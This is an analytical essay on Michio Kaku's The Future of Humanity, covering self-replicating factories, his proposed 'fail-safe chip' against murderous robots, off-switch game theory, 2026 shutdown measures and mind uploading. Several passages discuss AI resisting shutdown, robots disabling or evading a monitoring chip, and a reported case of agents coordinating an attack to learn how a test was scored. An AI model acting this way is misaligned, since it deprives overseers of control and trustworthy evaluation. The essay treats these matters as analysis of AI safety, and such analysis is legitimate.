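# Michio Kaku on self-replicating robots and posthumans in The Future of Humanity (2018)

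## The book and its plan for self-replicating robots

*The Future of Humanity* is a popular science book by the American physicist Michio Kaku about how people might settle other planets and, much later, other stars. Doubleday published it in February 2018. Kaku teaches at the City College of New York and works on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. The public knows him mainly through his bestsellers and television appearances.

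*Budoucnost lidstva*, the Czech edition of the book (Kaku, 2024), has three parts. The first covers leaving the Earth, the second covers travelling to the stars and opens with a chapter on robots, and the third covers life in the universe, including immortality, altered bodies and alien civilisations. In the prologue, Kaku writes that more than 99.9 percent of all species have died out, and that ice ages, supervolcanoes, asteroids or human weapons could make humans extinct too. In an interview titled *There's Only One Way For Humanity to Survive. Go To Mars*, Worrall (2018) put to him the line "Either we must leave the Earth or we will perish". Kaku's answer was milder. He said that nobody can move the whole population to Mars and that people should deal with global warming here, so a settlement elsewhere is "an insurance policy". He credits this idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, and it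 also appears in the book's prologue, so he did not soften the claim just for interviewers.

Kaku sorts modern technology into waves, first steam power, then electricity, then computers and lasers. The fourth wave is artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology, which he expects to make Mars habitable. Later chapters draw on transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. They also discuss posthumans, descendants of humans so altered by technology that "human" may no longer describe them. Before anyone can live on Mars, a settlement has to be built, and Kaku proposes that robots build it.

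### How the robots would copy themselves

A self-replicating robot is a machine, or a set of machines, that builds working copies of itself from local raw materials. Kaku expects engineers to have perfected the technology by the early twenty-second century. In the passages that readers have posted on Goodreads' *The Future of Humanity Quotes*, the scheme goes roughly like this:

1. Rockets carry a first team of robots to the Moon or Mars.
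2. Some of the robots mine the regolith, the loose dust and broken rock on the surface, while others build a factory.
3. Another set runs the factory, where it sorts, mills and smelts the raw material to separate out the metals.
4. The robots assemble those metals into laser stations and into a new batch of robots, which go back to step 2.

The plan is attractive because it returns to step 2. An ordinary factory makes goods at a steady rate, whereas a factory that also makes factories grows faster the bigger it gets. Kaku writes that the machines would "make unlimited copies of themselves cheaply and efficiently", a phrase that Mr Porter's *Why space is the place to be* also quotes.

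Kaku would have the robots reshape the Martian desert and set up large-scale farming there. They would also mine the asteroid belt, build banks of lasers on the Moon, assemble starships in orbit and prepare colonies on planets of other stars. Another job would be to build a chain of laser relay stations out to the Oort Cloud, a shell of comets around the solar system that may extend as far as three light-years. As a "nanoship" (a very small probe pushed by laser light) passed each station, the lasers there would fire and speed it on towards Alpha Centauri. The stations would run on fusion instead of sunlight.

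Kaku's plan also needs relay stations for laser porting, his scheme for beaming digitised minds to distant robots. In a National Space Society review, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Spasov suggests that an astute reader may wonder how anyone would set up the stations. Self-replicating robots are Kaku's nearest answer, so much of the later book depends on their ability to copy themselves.

### Von Neumann, Dyson and NASA

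Others had these ideas before Kaku. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, recounts that in 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined inhabited globes in space that would build more globes. The mathematician John von Neumann first worked out the logic of self-replication in the 1940s and 1950s.

Von Neumann had to answer an old objection. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) sets out the model he used to avoid this regress. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right ones together. When the new body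 is complete, the machine copies its own tape into it and switches it on. Because the machine follows the tape to build the body and then copies the tape without interpreting it, the tape does not need to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann found this version too informal to convince a determined sceptic, so he developed a mathematical one. It uses a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could carry out any computation, construct any pattern that the available parts allow, and therefore construct itself. This established that machine reproduction is logically possible, but not how to engineer it, because the machine in the "sea" model is supplied with ready-made parts.

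The physicist Freeman Dyson applied the idea to space. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the thought experiments from a lecture he gave in 1970. In one, a small rocket lands a self-copying machine on Saturn's icy moon Enceladus. Its offspring are miniature solar sailboats that each carry a block of ice to Mars, until rain falls there for the first time in a billion years. In another, a "rock-eater" multiplies across a desert on Earth, building itself out of silicon and aluminium and generating electricity. Dyson argued that solar power was expensive because of its capital cost, which a self-copying machine seems to avoid. Kaku relies on the same reasoning when he writes "cheaply".

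NASA briefly took the idea seriously. In 1979 its administrator, Robert Frosch, credited Dyson in a speech and proposed putting 100 tons of machinery on the Moon and letting it multiply for twenty years. According to Freitas and Merkle, a NASA working group had estimated that summer that an ordinary 100-ton plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a self-replicating plant that started at the same size would need fewer than twenty. The leaders of a 1980 summer study still planned to avoid full self-replication because they thought it too controversial, but Frosch arrived in the third week and insisted that they include it. Four participants formed a separate group to work on it.

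Their design is far more concrete than anything in Kaku's passages. The "seed" weighs 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It unpacks into a disc 120 metres across, with mining and paving robots, a chemical plant, workshops for casting and laser-cutting parts, an assembly section and a roof of solar cells, and it draws about 1.7 megawatts. The team's working assumption was that the seed would need one year to make its own mass in new machinery. They checked this against rough estimates for each subsystem and warned that the numbers were crude. The assumption matters because participants at a workshop just before the study had assumed five years for a similar factory in the asteroid belt, and at that pace everything described below would take five times as long.

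### Growth, closure and the parts from Earth

If every unit builds one copy a year and keeps working, the number of units after *t* years is 2 to the power *t*. That gives 1,024 units after ten years and about a million after twenty. In the NASA team's table, the number of units reaches 1,024 after eleven working years, because the seed spends its first year unpacking. Each working year in the table takes two calendar years, which fits a solar-powered plant that spends half its time in the dark, so the total is 22 calendar years.

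All this assumes that the factory can make every part of itself. Closure is the share of a replicating system's own parts and materials that it can make without outside supply. Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies that estimated attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent, though for space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. They call the rest "vitamin parts," which include microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments and other things that are light but hard to make.

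Take the optimistic end, 96 percent. Each new 100-tonne unit then needs 4 tonnes from Earth.

| Years | Units | Total mass (tonnes) | Parts shipped from Earth so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 4,092 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.3 million | about 131,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million | about 4.2 million |

Sending up parts is still worthwhile, since each tonne yields 25 tonnes of working factory. But the shipments needed double every year along with the factories, and eventually exceed what rockets can carry. If Earth can deliver 1,000 tonnes a year, enough for 250 copies, the fleet outgrows that supply in the ninth year, when it needs parts for 256. From then on it can add only 250 units a year, so after twenty years it has about 3,250 units instead of a million. Making "unlimited copies" cheaply therefore requires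 closure of 100 percent or extremely close to it.

The last few percent of closure are the hardest to achieve, partly because some elements are scarce in lunar soil. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. More than 90 percent closure would require between 2 and 14 kilograms. Complete closure would require 45 in the team's own design, which was limited to 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for a mix of 84 elements like that of American industry. Copper, for instance, makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil in the lunar maria, the dark plains, and the design uses aluminium wire instead.

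The other part is a more practical regress than von Neumann's. When the designers find a component that the factory cannot make, they add a machine to make it, and that machine has components of its own. The list of parts eventually ends if each part requires fewer than one new part on average, and otherwise it never ends.

In Kaku's defense, human industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, so full closure must be possible at some size. A fleet of a thousand factories might support a microchip plant that a single seed could not. Closure would then rise as the fleet grew, perhaps before shipments from Earth became the bottleneck. But the NASA team wrote that the size of the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" remained unknown, and the feasibility of Kaku's plan depends more on that size than on anything about the robots themselves.

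Closure also depends on the soil where the machine operates. A factory that can copy itself from lunar regolith might not be able to do so on an Oort Cloud comet, which has a great deal of ice and where the factory would need a fusion reactor instead of its solar roof. Kaku's relay stations would probably require a different machine, and having to build its own reactor would make closure harder to achieve.

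Even with perfect closure, the Moon's surface area would limit growth. The NASA team estimated that about three billion seed units would cover it, a number that yearly doubling would reach in less than 32 years.

### Where the technology stands

The 1980 team proposed starting with a computer with robot arms that would assemble a second computer and set of arms from ready-made modules. Later versions would start from smaller components such as motors and gears, and eventually the arms would build the machines that make the components. NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan, and Frosch left the agency in 1981.

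Most later proposals are less ambitious. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a scheme by Philip Metzger and colleagues to send almost self-replicating robot factories to the Moon, relying on AI and 3D printing. At Carleton University in Canada, Alex Ellery's group is working on printing the parts that are hardest to make, which account for much of the vitamin list. *Are self replicating machines feasible* reports preliminary attempts to print motors and electronics using only lunar materials, and concludes that physical self-replicating machines are "within reach". But Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements*, which covers Ellery's work, describes a plan in which circuits, motors and sensors come from Earth at first, and expects full autonomy to need considerable advances in AI. Better AI would help a factory run itself, but would do much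 less to supply it with materials such as copper.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated a machine that builds a working copy of itself from lunar or Martian soil, or from simulated soil on Earth. No one seems to be manufacturing anything from such soil on the Moon or Mars either. Kaku still recommended the robots in a later interview, as a way to house a million people on Mars. Freethink's *Michio Kaku makes 3 predictions about the future* adds that this "does require inventing them first".

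### What could go wrong without self-awareness

Freitas and Gilbreath state that self-replicating systems might become a threat "independent of their intelligence". They were most worried about Earth, where a freely copying system could compete with people for space and energy, or bury them in its waste. One of their examples is a self-copying barge that harvests minerals from the sea. Dyson had pointed out that the barges would grow so numerous that they would collide, and their wrecks would pile up along the coasts. Kaku's robots would work on other worlds, which removes most of this danger while few people live there, but he plans for people to follow.

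The team thought large factories would be fairly easy to control. The instructions could include a counter that stops the copying after a set number of generations, and a radio signal from Earth could cut off each factory's single central power supply. They were less comfortable about machines of between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might multiply until people could no longer keep track of them. They suggested using predator machines to hunt down the surplus and take it apart, but admitted that the predators would also need careful control.

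Copying errors could defeat the counter. Freitas and Merkle reproduce an early proposal for replicating space probes that includes the question "What if they start to mutate?" Most errors in the tape would produce a machine that does not work. But if one copy in 100,000 came out with a broken counter and no other fault, a fleet of a million would contain about ten such machines, and those ten would keep doubling after the rest stopped on schedule. This is natural selection, which needs only inherited variation that affects how many copies a machine makes. Bernal expected something like it among his globes, which would compete for sunlight and asteroid material until some left the solar system.

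It is hard to judge how much weight to give this worry. Machines are not bound by the error rates of living cells, and a factory could compare each new tape with the original before switching the copy on. That would make harmful mutations rare, though the factory must also copy the checking equipment correctly. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises a more extreme version of the worry from Sagan and William Newman, who argued that replicating probes would consume so much of the galaxy's raw material that any civilisation able to build them would see doing so as suicidal. Their argument assumes unchecked copying across the galaxy, so it has little bearing on a few thousand factories on the Moon.

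The vitamin parts hurt the economics, but they would be a useful safeguard. A factory that cannot make its own microchips stops multiplying when the shipments stop, even if its counter no longer works. On the same principle, the NASA team considered selling factories deliberately made unable to reproduce, and foresaw a black market in kits to restore that ability. Kaku's plan needs full closure, and every step towards it would weaken this safeguard.

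In the passages on Goodreads, Kaku presents exponential growth only as a benefit and does not mention runaway copying or mutation. When promoting the book in Curiosity Daily's *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, he described a danger that begins only when robots become self-aware.

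## Self-aware robots and the chip meant to stop them

In 2017 the billionaires Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk disagreed publicly about artificial intelligence. Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, expected it to make society richer, while Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, thought it might threaten human existence. Michio Kaku discussed the dispute on CNN that July, according to his official website, and he returned to it in the book.

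In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from the book, Kaku thinks Zuckerberg is right about AI in the short term and Musk in the long term. He expects AI to help build cities in space, make goods cheaper and create jobs in a robotics industry that might become enormous. He thinks it will become dangerous later, when robots become self-aware.

### From programmed goals to their own goals

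Robots now take their goals from programmers and do not know that they are robots. Kaku thinks they may one day set their own goals, and may then notice that they want something different from what people want. They could then become a threat, especially to people in lunar bases and Martian cities, who would rely on robots to keep those places running. Robots that no longer needed people might take over the colonies.

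This argument has a gap, because Kaku does not explain in this passage where a robot's new goals would come from. Being able to picture itself in the future makes a robot better at working out how to reach its goal, but does not give it a different one.

Kaku describes how others see the outcome. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machines to match or surpass human intelligence by about 2045, and then to improve themselves generation after generation to everyone's benefit. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor thinks a religious impulse drives much of that hope. Kaku also cites an unnamed computer scientist who is no more worried about machine intelligence than about overpopulation on Mars, an awkward comparison because the book advocates settling Mars. Kaku's example of the worst case is *The Terminator*, in which the military computer network Skynet becomes conscious and tries to wipe out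 humanity.

### The space-time theory of consciousness

To say when a robot would become self-aware, Kaku uses his space-time theory of consciousness. It defines consciousness as the process of building a model of oneself, using many feedback loops, to reach a goal. Kaku grades consciousness by the number and kind of loops. A thermostat has one loop, in which it measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes its next reading.

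| Level | What the model covers | Kaku's examples | Part of the human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few physical quantities | Thermostat (one loop), flower (perhaps ten) | None |
| 1 | Position in space | Reptiles, fruit flies, mosquitoes | The back |
| 2 | Relations with others in a group | Social animals | The limbic system, in the centre |
| 3 | Time, especially the future | Humans | The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead |

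In the book, Kaku defines self-awareness as the ability to place oneself in a model of the future in line with one's goal. He had given a similar definition when Nautilus interviewed him about an earlier book, *The Future of the Mind*. His example was Watson, the IBM program that beat two people on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had no model of itself as a machine or of its opponents as human, so it could not know that it had won. In *The Future of Humanity*, he puts the best robots of the time at the bottom of level 1. Some programs could model the future, but only in a very narrow field such as the board game Go.

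Kaku calls his theory of consciousness testable and falsifiable, and parts of it are. Researchers can test his claim that dogs don't plan for tomorrow. But if a dog did plan, it would just move up a level in the theory. No experiment could show that consciousness consists of planning, because Kaku has made that true by definition.

An office block with 500 thermostats has fifty times as many feedback loops as Kaku's flower, but hardly anyone would call it more conscious. Kaku could answer that all 500 loops are of the same simple kind, so the building stays at level 0. In that case, his measure of consciousness would depend almost entirely on the kind of loop rather than the number.

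Many philosophers would object that the theory leaves out feeling, since a machine could model itself in space, society and time without experiencing anything. When Nautilus asked about the sensation of redness, Kaku predicted that the question would fade away, as he thinks "What is life?" did once biologists understood the details. He thinks a future robot with the right sensors would know the physics, history and poetry of red better than any person, and that it would then be irrelevant to ask whether the robot really understood red. This does not quite answer the objection. In the same interview he says that blind people do not understand redness, although a blind scholar could learn all the physics and poetry. The sensors must therefore contribute something beyond knowledge, but he does not say what.

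For the question of danger, though, this hardly matters. A robot that plans against people is a threat whether or not it feels anything.

### Does the danger start with self-awareness?

Many AI researchers would say the risk starts earlier. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, traces it to objectives that people have unintentionally got wrong. The paper also argues that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while switched off, so staying on helps it to do what it was told.

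The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar point in answers collected in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), where he said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without having anything against ants. On this view, Kaku's argument doesn't need the missing step in which robots invent their own goals, because the goals programmers give them may be bad enough.

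Kaku's own example fits this view rather well. In his summary of *The Terminator*, the military builds Skynet to remove the threat of nuclear war, but its consciousness frightens them and they try to switch it off. Skynet then attacks the human race, which would achieve the goal the military gave it, since without humans there can be no nuclear war.

Still, the two views overlap. To keep itself from being switched off, the coffee robot has to foresee a future in which it is off and the coffee is not there. It is then placing itself in a model of the future in line with its goal, which is how Kaku defines self-awareness. He and Russell could agree that machines become much harder to control once they include themselves in their plans. They would disagree about the danger before then. If wrong goals are enough to cause harm, a machine at level 1 can already do serious damage, and it would be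 a mistake to wait for self-awareness before working on safeguards.

### The timetable, then and now

In the book, Kaku says nobody knows when robots will become self-aware, but it may happen by the end of this century. He was more specific in a Reddit Q&A in February 2018. Rivers (2018), in *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts*, quotes him as saying that robots had "the intelligence of a bug" and could barely cross a room. He expected them to become as smart as a mouse over the decades, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. Around that point, near the end of the century, he thought they might become dangerous and even replace people. He told Curiosity Daily the next month that progress was "very slow".

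Monkeys are an odd choice of threshold. Kaku told Curiosity Daily that monkeys are self-aware because they know they are not human, but in the book he says that animals live only in the present, so they cannot place themselves in a model of the future. By the book's definition, a robot could be as smart as a monkey and still not be self-aware. Kaku seems to use the word more loosely in his timetable than in his theory.

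Kaku's forecast has held up very differently for software and for machines with bodies. AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated and joined an attack on another company, apparently to find out how a test was scored. An agent that acts now because of how someone will score it later is arguably placing itself in a model of the future. If that is enough for Kaku's definition, software met it more than seventy years early. He might reply that he meant a richer model, covering many situations instead of one test, but his definition has no such requirement.

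Physical robots are much closer to Kaku's schedule, though he understated their abilities even in 2018. Boston Dynamics had released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip in November 2017. On Reddit, Kaku listed picking up garbage, fixing a toilet, building a house and solving a crime as simple tasks far beyond any robot. In December 2026, robots still appear unable to fix toilets or build houses without human help. Kaku was wrong to group solving a crime with these tasks, because it is mostly reasoning. His ladder of animals wrongly assumes that machines will gain abilities in roughly the order that evolution produced them.

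Slow progress in robot bodies is only partly reassuring for Kaku's colonies, because a program that controls a Martian city's air supply could endanger its residents without having a body.

There is a separate dispute about whether any of these systems is conscious in the ordinary sense. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, thinks AI is already conscious. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, reports that technology companies claim machines will soon be able to have their own agendas, which bears more directly on Kaku's argument.

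Kaku has been less impressed. He told CNN (2023) that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders" that splice together what people have put on the web and cannot tell true from false. That describes a machine that produces text on request, but it is a rather poor description of an agent that pursues a task for hours. By December 2025 he was calling AI a "double-edged sword" on Fox News. The announcement on his website describes the threat and the opportunity as equal. It does not mention the threat being a century away or give a new date, and he does not appear to have published a revised timetable.

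### What the chip would have to do

In the book, Kaku proposes giving self-aware robots "a fail-safe chip that will shut them off if they have murderous thoughts". The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Future of Humanity' recommends evacuating Earth* quotes the line to make fun of it. Such a chip would have to do several difficult things at once.

The chip would have to recognise a dangerous intention. It must let a robot guard think about murder in order to prevent one, but it must also stop Hawking's dam builder from building the dam, even though the builder has no murderous thoughts. To tell these cases apart, the chip would have to understand what a plan will do to people, which would make it a capable AI in its own right. Someone would then have to make sure that its judgement was sound.

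Even rare false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a Martian settlement has 10,000 robots and each forms 1,000 plans a day. A chip that wrongly flags one harmless plan in a million would still shut down ten robots every day. That would be a nuisance on Earth, but on Mars one of the ten might be running the air supply, and shutting it down could kill the people the chip was meant to protect. Engineers call a device fail-safe when its failure leaves everyone safe, so a chip that can stop a robot people need to stay alive is not fail-safe.

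The chip would also have to act in time. If a robot opened a valve or sent instructions to other machines before the chip reacted, shutting the robot down would not undo that. Robots in Kaku's scheme build more robots, so each new one would need a chip too.

Finally, the chip would have to survive the robot's attempts to remove it, and Kaku admits that it would not do so forever. He told Curiosity Daily that self-aware robots could remove it in the 22nd century, and suggested that people should then merge with them. In the Reddit session, which Pursuit's *Prominent Futurist Has A Chilling Prediction About Robots* also covers, he placed the chip's failure "centuries from now". If the earlier date is right, the chip might protect people for only a few decades, since he does not expect to need it until about 2100.

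A robot could also defeat the chip without tampering with it. If engineers scrap the designs that trigger the chip and keep the rest, they will end up with robots that have no dangerous plans or robots whose dangerous plans the chip cannot recognise, and the two look the same from the outside.

### Asimov's laws

When Kaku described the chip to Curiosity Daily, it reminded the host of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who introduced three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

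The host then asked about people who want robots to kill. Kaku answered that a robot whose master is a serial killer could not obey all the laws at once and would shut down. But Asimov's laws have an order of priority. The first law overrides an order to kill, so the robot would refuse the order and keep running. The real difficulty arises when every option harms someone. Shutting down does not solve it, because the first law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing.

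Hiraga, who interviewed Kaku for the newspaper *Pacific Citizen*, asked him whether the three laws were sufficient and what he would change. Kaku did not propose any changes and said that robots would need the chip once they reached monkey intelligence.

James Barrat argues in *Our Final Invention* that the laws are too vague to work, since words such as "injure" and even "human" have no precise meaning. He also imagines a person telling a robot to put dimethylmercury in someone's shampoo. If the robot did not know that dimethylmercury is a poison, it would not recognise that it was breaking a law. Kaku's chip would not stop it either, because the robot would have no murderous thought for the chip to detect.

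### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

In Kaku's plan, whether a robot can remove the chip depends on the robot's skill and the chip's defences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask instead what would give a robot an incentive to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

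Suppose the robot thinks the action has a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 of being worth −20. Its options are then worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows which case it is: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot has a reason to protect its own off switch.

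Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring to a perfect human are both worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If it thinks the human might make a mistake, deferring is worth less than acting, and it has a reason to disable the switch. The table shows the same calculation for robots with different degrees of confidence, along with the error rate at which each would stop deferring if the human were equally likely to block a good action and to allow a bad one.

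| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Stops deferring if the human errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% of the time |

Past its limit, the robot in the first row switches itself off, and the others bypass the switch. The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

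*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the main result by proving that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

Kaku's chip can play the human's role in this game. Even a robot that cared only about people's welfare would want the chip removed if it was 99 percent sure of its plans and thought the chip was wrong one time in twenty.

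The robot Kaku fears is worse, because it has goals of its own. The result depends on the robot wanting what is best for the human, since otherwise it has no use for what it can learn from the human's decision. A robot that wants the colony for itself learns only that someone is in its way. Designers therefore have to build in uncertainty about human wishes before the robot can plan around them. Kaku would add the chip "when self-aware robots do arrive", which by his own definition is when robots can first foresee being shut down.

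### Shutdown measures in 2026

AI developers now describe shutdown measures, but none closely resembles the chip. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is separate from the model, so the model has no chip to remove, though an agent that broke into the surrounding computers might still interfere with the system. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment for such weaknesses. The 35 seconds start with the order, so someone or something must first notice the problem, which is the job Kaku gives to the chip.

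Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026), is closer in spirit to the off-switch game. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows only what the company wants its models to do.

A central switch also works best when the machine is nearby. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a warning from a robot on Mars and the halt order sent in reply could take three-quarters of an hour. Kaku is right that a colony would need to be able to stop its robots on the spot. But the switch would probably be safer with the colonists, or in a separate system that the robots could not reach, than inside the robot's head.

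## Posthumans, uploaded minds and laser porting

Kaku thinks people should merge with robots once robots can remove their fail-safe chips. On Curiosity Daily he used "merge" to mean two different things. One is becoming an enhanced person, who looks much as people do now but has superhuman powers. The other is downloading one's consciousness into a "mechanical avatar", a robot body that could survive in almost any environment. The avatar is far more ambitious because it depends on reproducing a human mind in a computer.

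Kaku doubts that people who merge with machines will look strange, because of what he calls the caveman principle. He argues that human emotions have hardly changed in 100,000 years, so people who have food, shelter and a mate will still want admiration, which they wouldn't get as brains in vats. This seems a reasonable guess about the first people to merge. But it assumes that human desires stay fixed, and people who can edit their genes and alter their brains might change their desires too.

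### Would merging remove the danger?

Merging would not change the robots' goals. If half the people in a Martian city became superhuman, the residents would just have a better chance of winning a fight against its robots. In Peikoff's interview for the book's release, *Michio Kaku Talks Life on Mars, Genetic Engineering, and Immortality*, Kaku says he would prefer to merge "rather than have to compete with robots". Merging would avoid that competition only if no capable robots remained outside the merger. Someone would have to stop people from building independent ones, and a society that could enforce such a ban would have much less need to merge.

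Merged people could also be dangerous. Some humans have murderous thoughts, and merging would give them superhuman bodies to act on those thoughts. Kaku does not seem to propose a chip for merged people.

Kaku expects the rich to get the technology first and everyone else later, as happened with air travel. But the first airline passengers had no power to stop others from flying, whereas the first superhumans might well be able to keep their powers to themselves. Kaku told Peikoff that the question with any technology is "who wields it", and merging makes that question more urgent.

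### Enhanced humans and separate species

Transhumanists tend to welcome much larger changes than Kaku does in interviews. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner describes the transhuman as a stage between the human and the posthuman, and says a key premise of the movement is that becoming posthuman is desirable. Kaku told Peikoff that people would modify their genes "a little bit" and look basically the same hundreds of thousands of years from now.

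In passages on Goodreads, Kaku expects people to switch on lights, dictate letters and pilot spaceships by thought alone, and imagines master builders on Mars directing robots with their minds. He cites a $65 million Pentagon grant from 2017 for a chip that could analyse a million neurons, or one in every 100,000 by the book's count of 100 billion neurons in a brain.

Thought control is still one of his safer predictions. *Dreaming in Code*, a review of Kaku's previous book by the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2014), opens with an early example, a plan for a paralysed teenager to take the first kick of that year's World Cup in a robotic exoskeleton, using a helmet that reads brain signals. Paralysed people with brain implants have since moved cursors and produced speech by thought. Kaku's master builders would have to live on or near Mars, though, because commands from Earth would arrive minutes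 late.

Kaku also warns that genetically enhanced humans in different parts of the solar system might become separate species and go to war. Separation alone would take a very long time to produce new species, but genetic engineering could be much faster. A colony on Mars might adapt its children to low gravity, while one on a moon of Jupiter adapted them to radiation. This risk weakens his case for settling other planets as an insurance policy against disasters such as an asteroid impact, because the settlers' descendants might become enemies of the people on Earth.

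When Peikoff asked whether people should be free to enhance themselves, Kaku talked about children instead. He wants laws to stop parents from "going crazy" with genetic engineering, though he would allow some tinkering. He added that governments may have to slow the field, because nobody can recall a life form once it reproduces. He wants democratic debate to settle the moral questions.

He also said that people today cannot dictate the morality of the next century. The Catholic Church denounced the first test-tube baby, and now hardly anyone notices test-tube babies. These two positions are compatible if each generation makes its own laws and the next can repeal them. But a later generation could not so easily reverse changes to its own genes. The laws would also be difficult to enforce. Kaku told Curiosity Daily that nobody is working out how to govern colonies in space, where he expects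 humans to diverge.

### Three routes to a digital mind

Uploading means reproducing a person's mind in a computer or robot. Kaku describes three ways to make a digital version of someone, which differ greatly in what they would preserve.

The easiest method is to build a likeness from records. A company collects someone's emails, card payments, photographs and videos, and a program learns to imitate that person. Kaku imagines library visitors chatting with a hologram of Winston Churchill. Curiosity Daily's hosts gave the real example of Eugenia Kuyda, co-founder of the startup Luka, who built a chatbot from thousands of text messages she had exchanged with a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. A chatbot built from the same messages with today's language models could be much more fluent. But this kind of likeness copies what someone said and wrote, and the program can only infer what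 they kept to themselves.

Another route is to map a person's connectome, all the connections between the neurons in the brain, and use the map to simulate that brain on a computer. The simulation would include memories the person never wrote down, if the map captures whatever stores them.

In an interview with Kaku, the computer scientist Hans Moravec proposed the third route. In the book's account, a surgeon removes one neuron at a time and builds a transistor version of it inside a robot, with a cable linking the new neurons to the old brain. The patient stays conscious throughout. When the surgeon has replaced all 100 billion neurons and cut the cable, the patient looks back from the robot at a body with no brain. At one neuron per second, this would take about 3,200 years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace more than a million neurons every second.

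Kaku does not always distinguish between these routes. In New Zealand Geographic's *Do we need another planet to colonise?*, he describes a hologram built from everything known about someone's personality, then sending that information to the Moon by laser. Sending a chatbot this way would be fairly easy, but laser porting as he describes it elsewhere needs the connectome, which is much harder to get.

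### How laser porting would work

Kaku, in *How your immortal consciousness will travel the universe*, describes a traveller who has breakfast in New York, brunch on the Moon, lunch on Mars and tea in the asteroid belt, and is back on Earth that evening. Each leg of the trip would need six steps:

1. Map every connection in the traveller's brain.
2. Encode the map as a string of bits.
3. Transmit the bits with a laser.
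4. Receive them at the destination and store them.
5. Run the map on a computer, as a simulation of the brain.
6. Connect the simulation to a robot body, so that it can move the body and get signals from its sensors.

Kaku gives the travel time as one second to the Moon, 20 minutes to Mars and four years to Alpha Centauri. These figures are about right for light, although it often reaches Mars sooner. But they are only the time each bit spends in transit. The traveller cannot wake up until the last bit arrives, so the total time also depends on the size of the file.

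Suppose a brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 10 bytes to describe, about five to identify the neuron at the other end and five for the connection's strength and type. The whole map is then 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits.

The best available guide to the speed of such a link is a NASA experiment that sent data by laser from the Psyche spacecraft. JPL's *NASA’s Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025) gives its top rate as 267 megabits per second. At that rate:

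8 × 10^15 ÷ (267 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 347 days

Fibre Systems' *NASA’s laser comms demo makes deep space record, completes first phase* reports that the link still reached its top rate at 33 million miles, about the closest Mars comes to Earth. At 140 million miles, roughly the average distance to Mars, NASA recorded 25 megabits per second.

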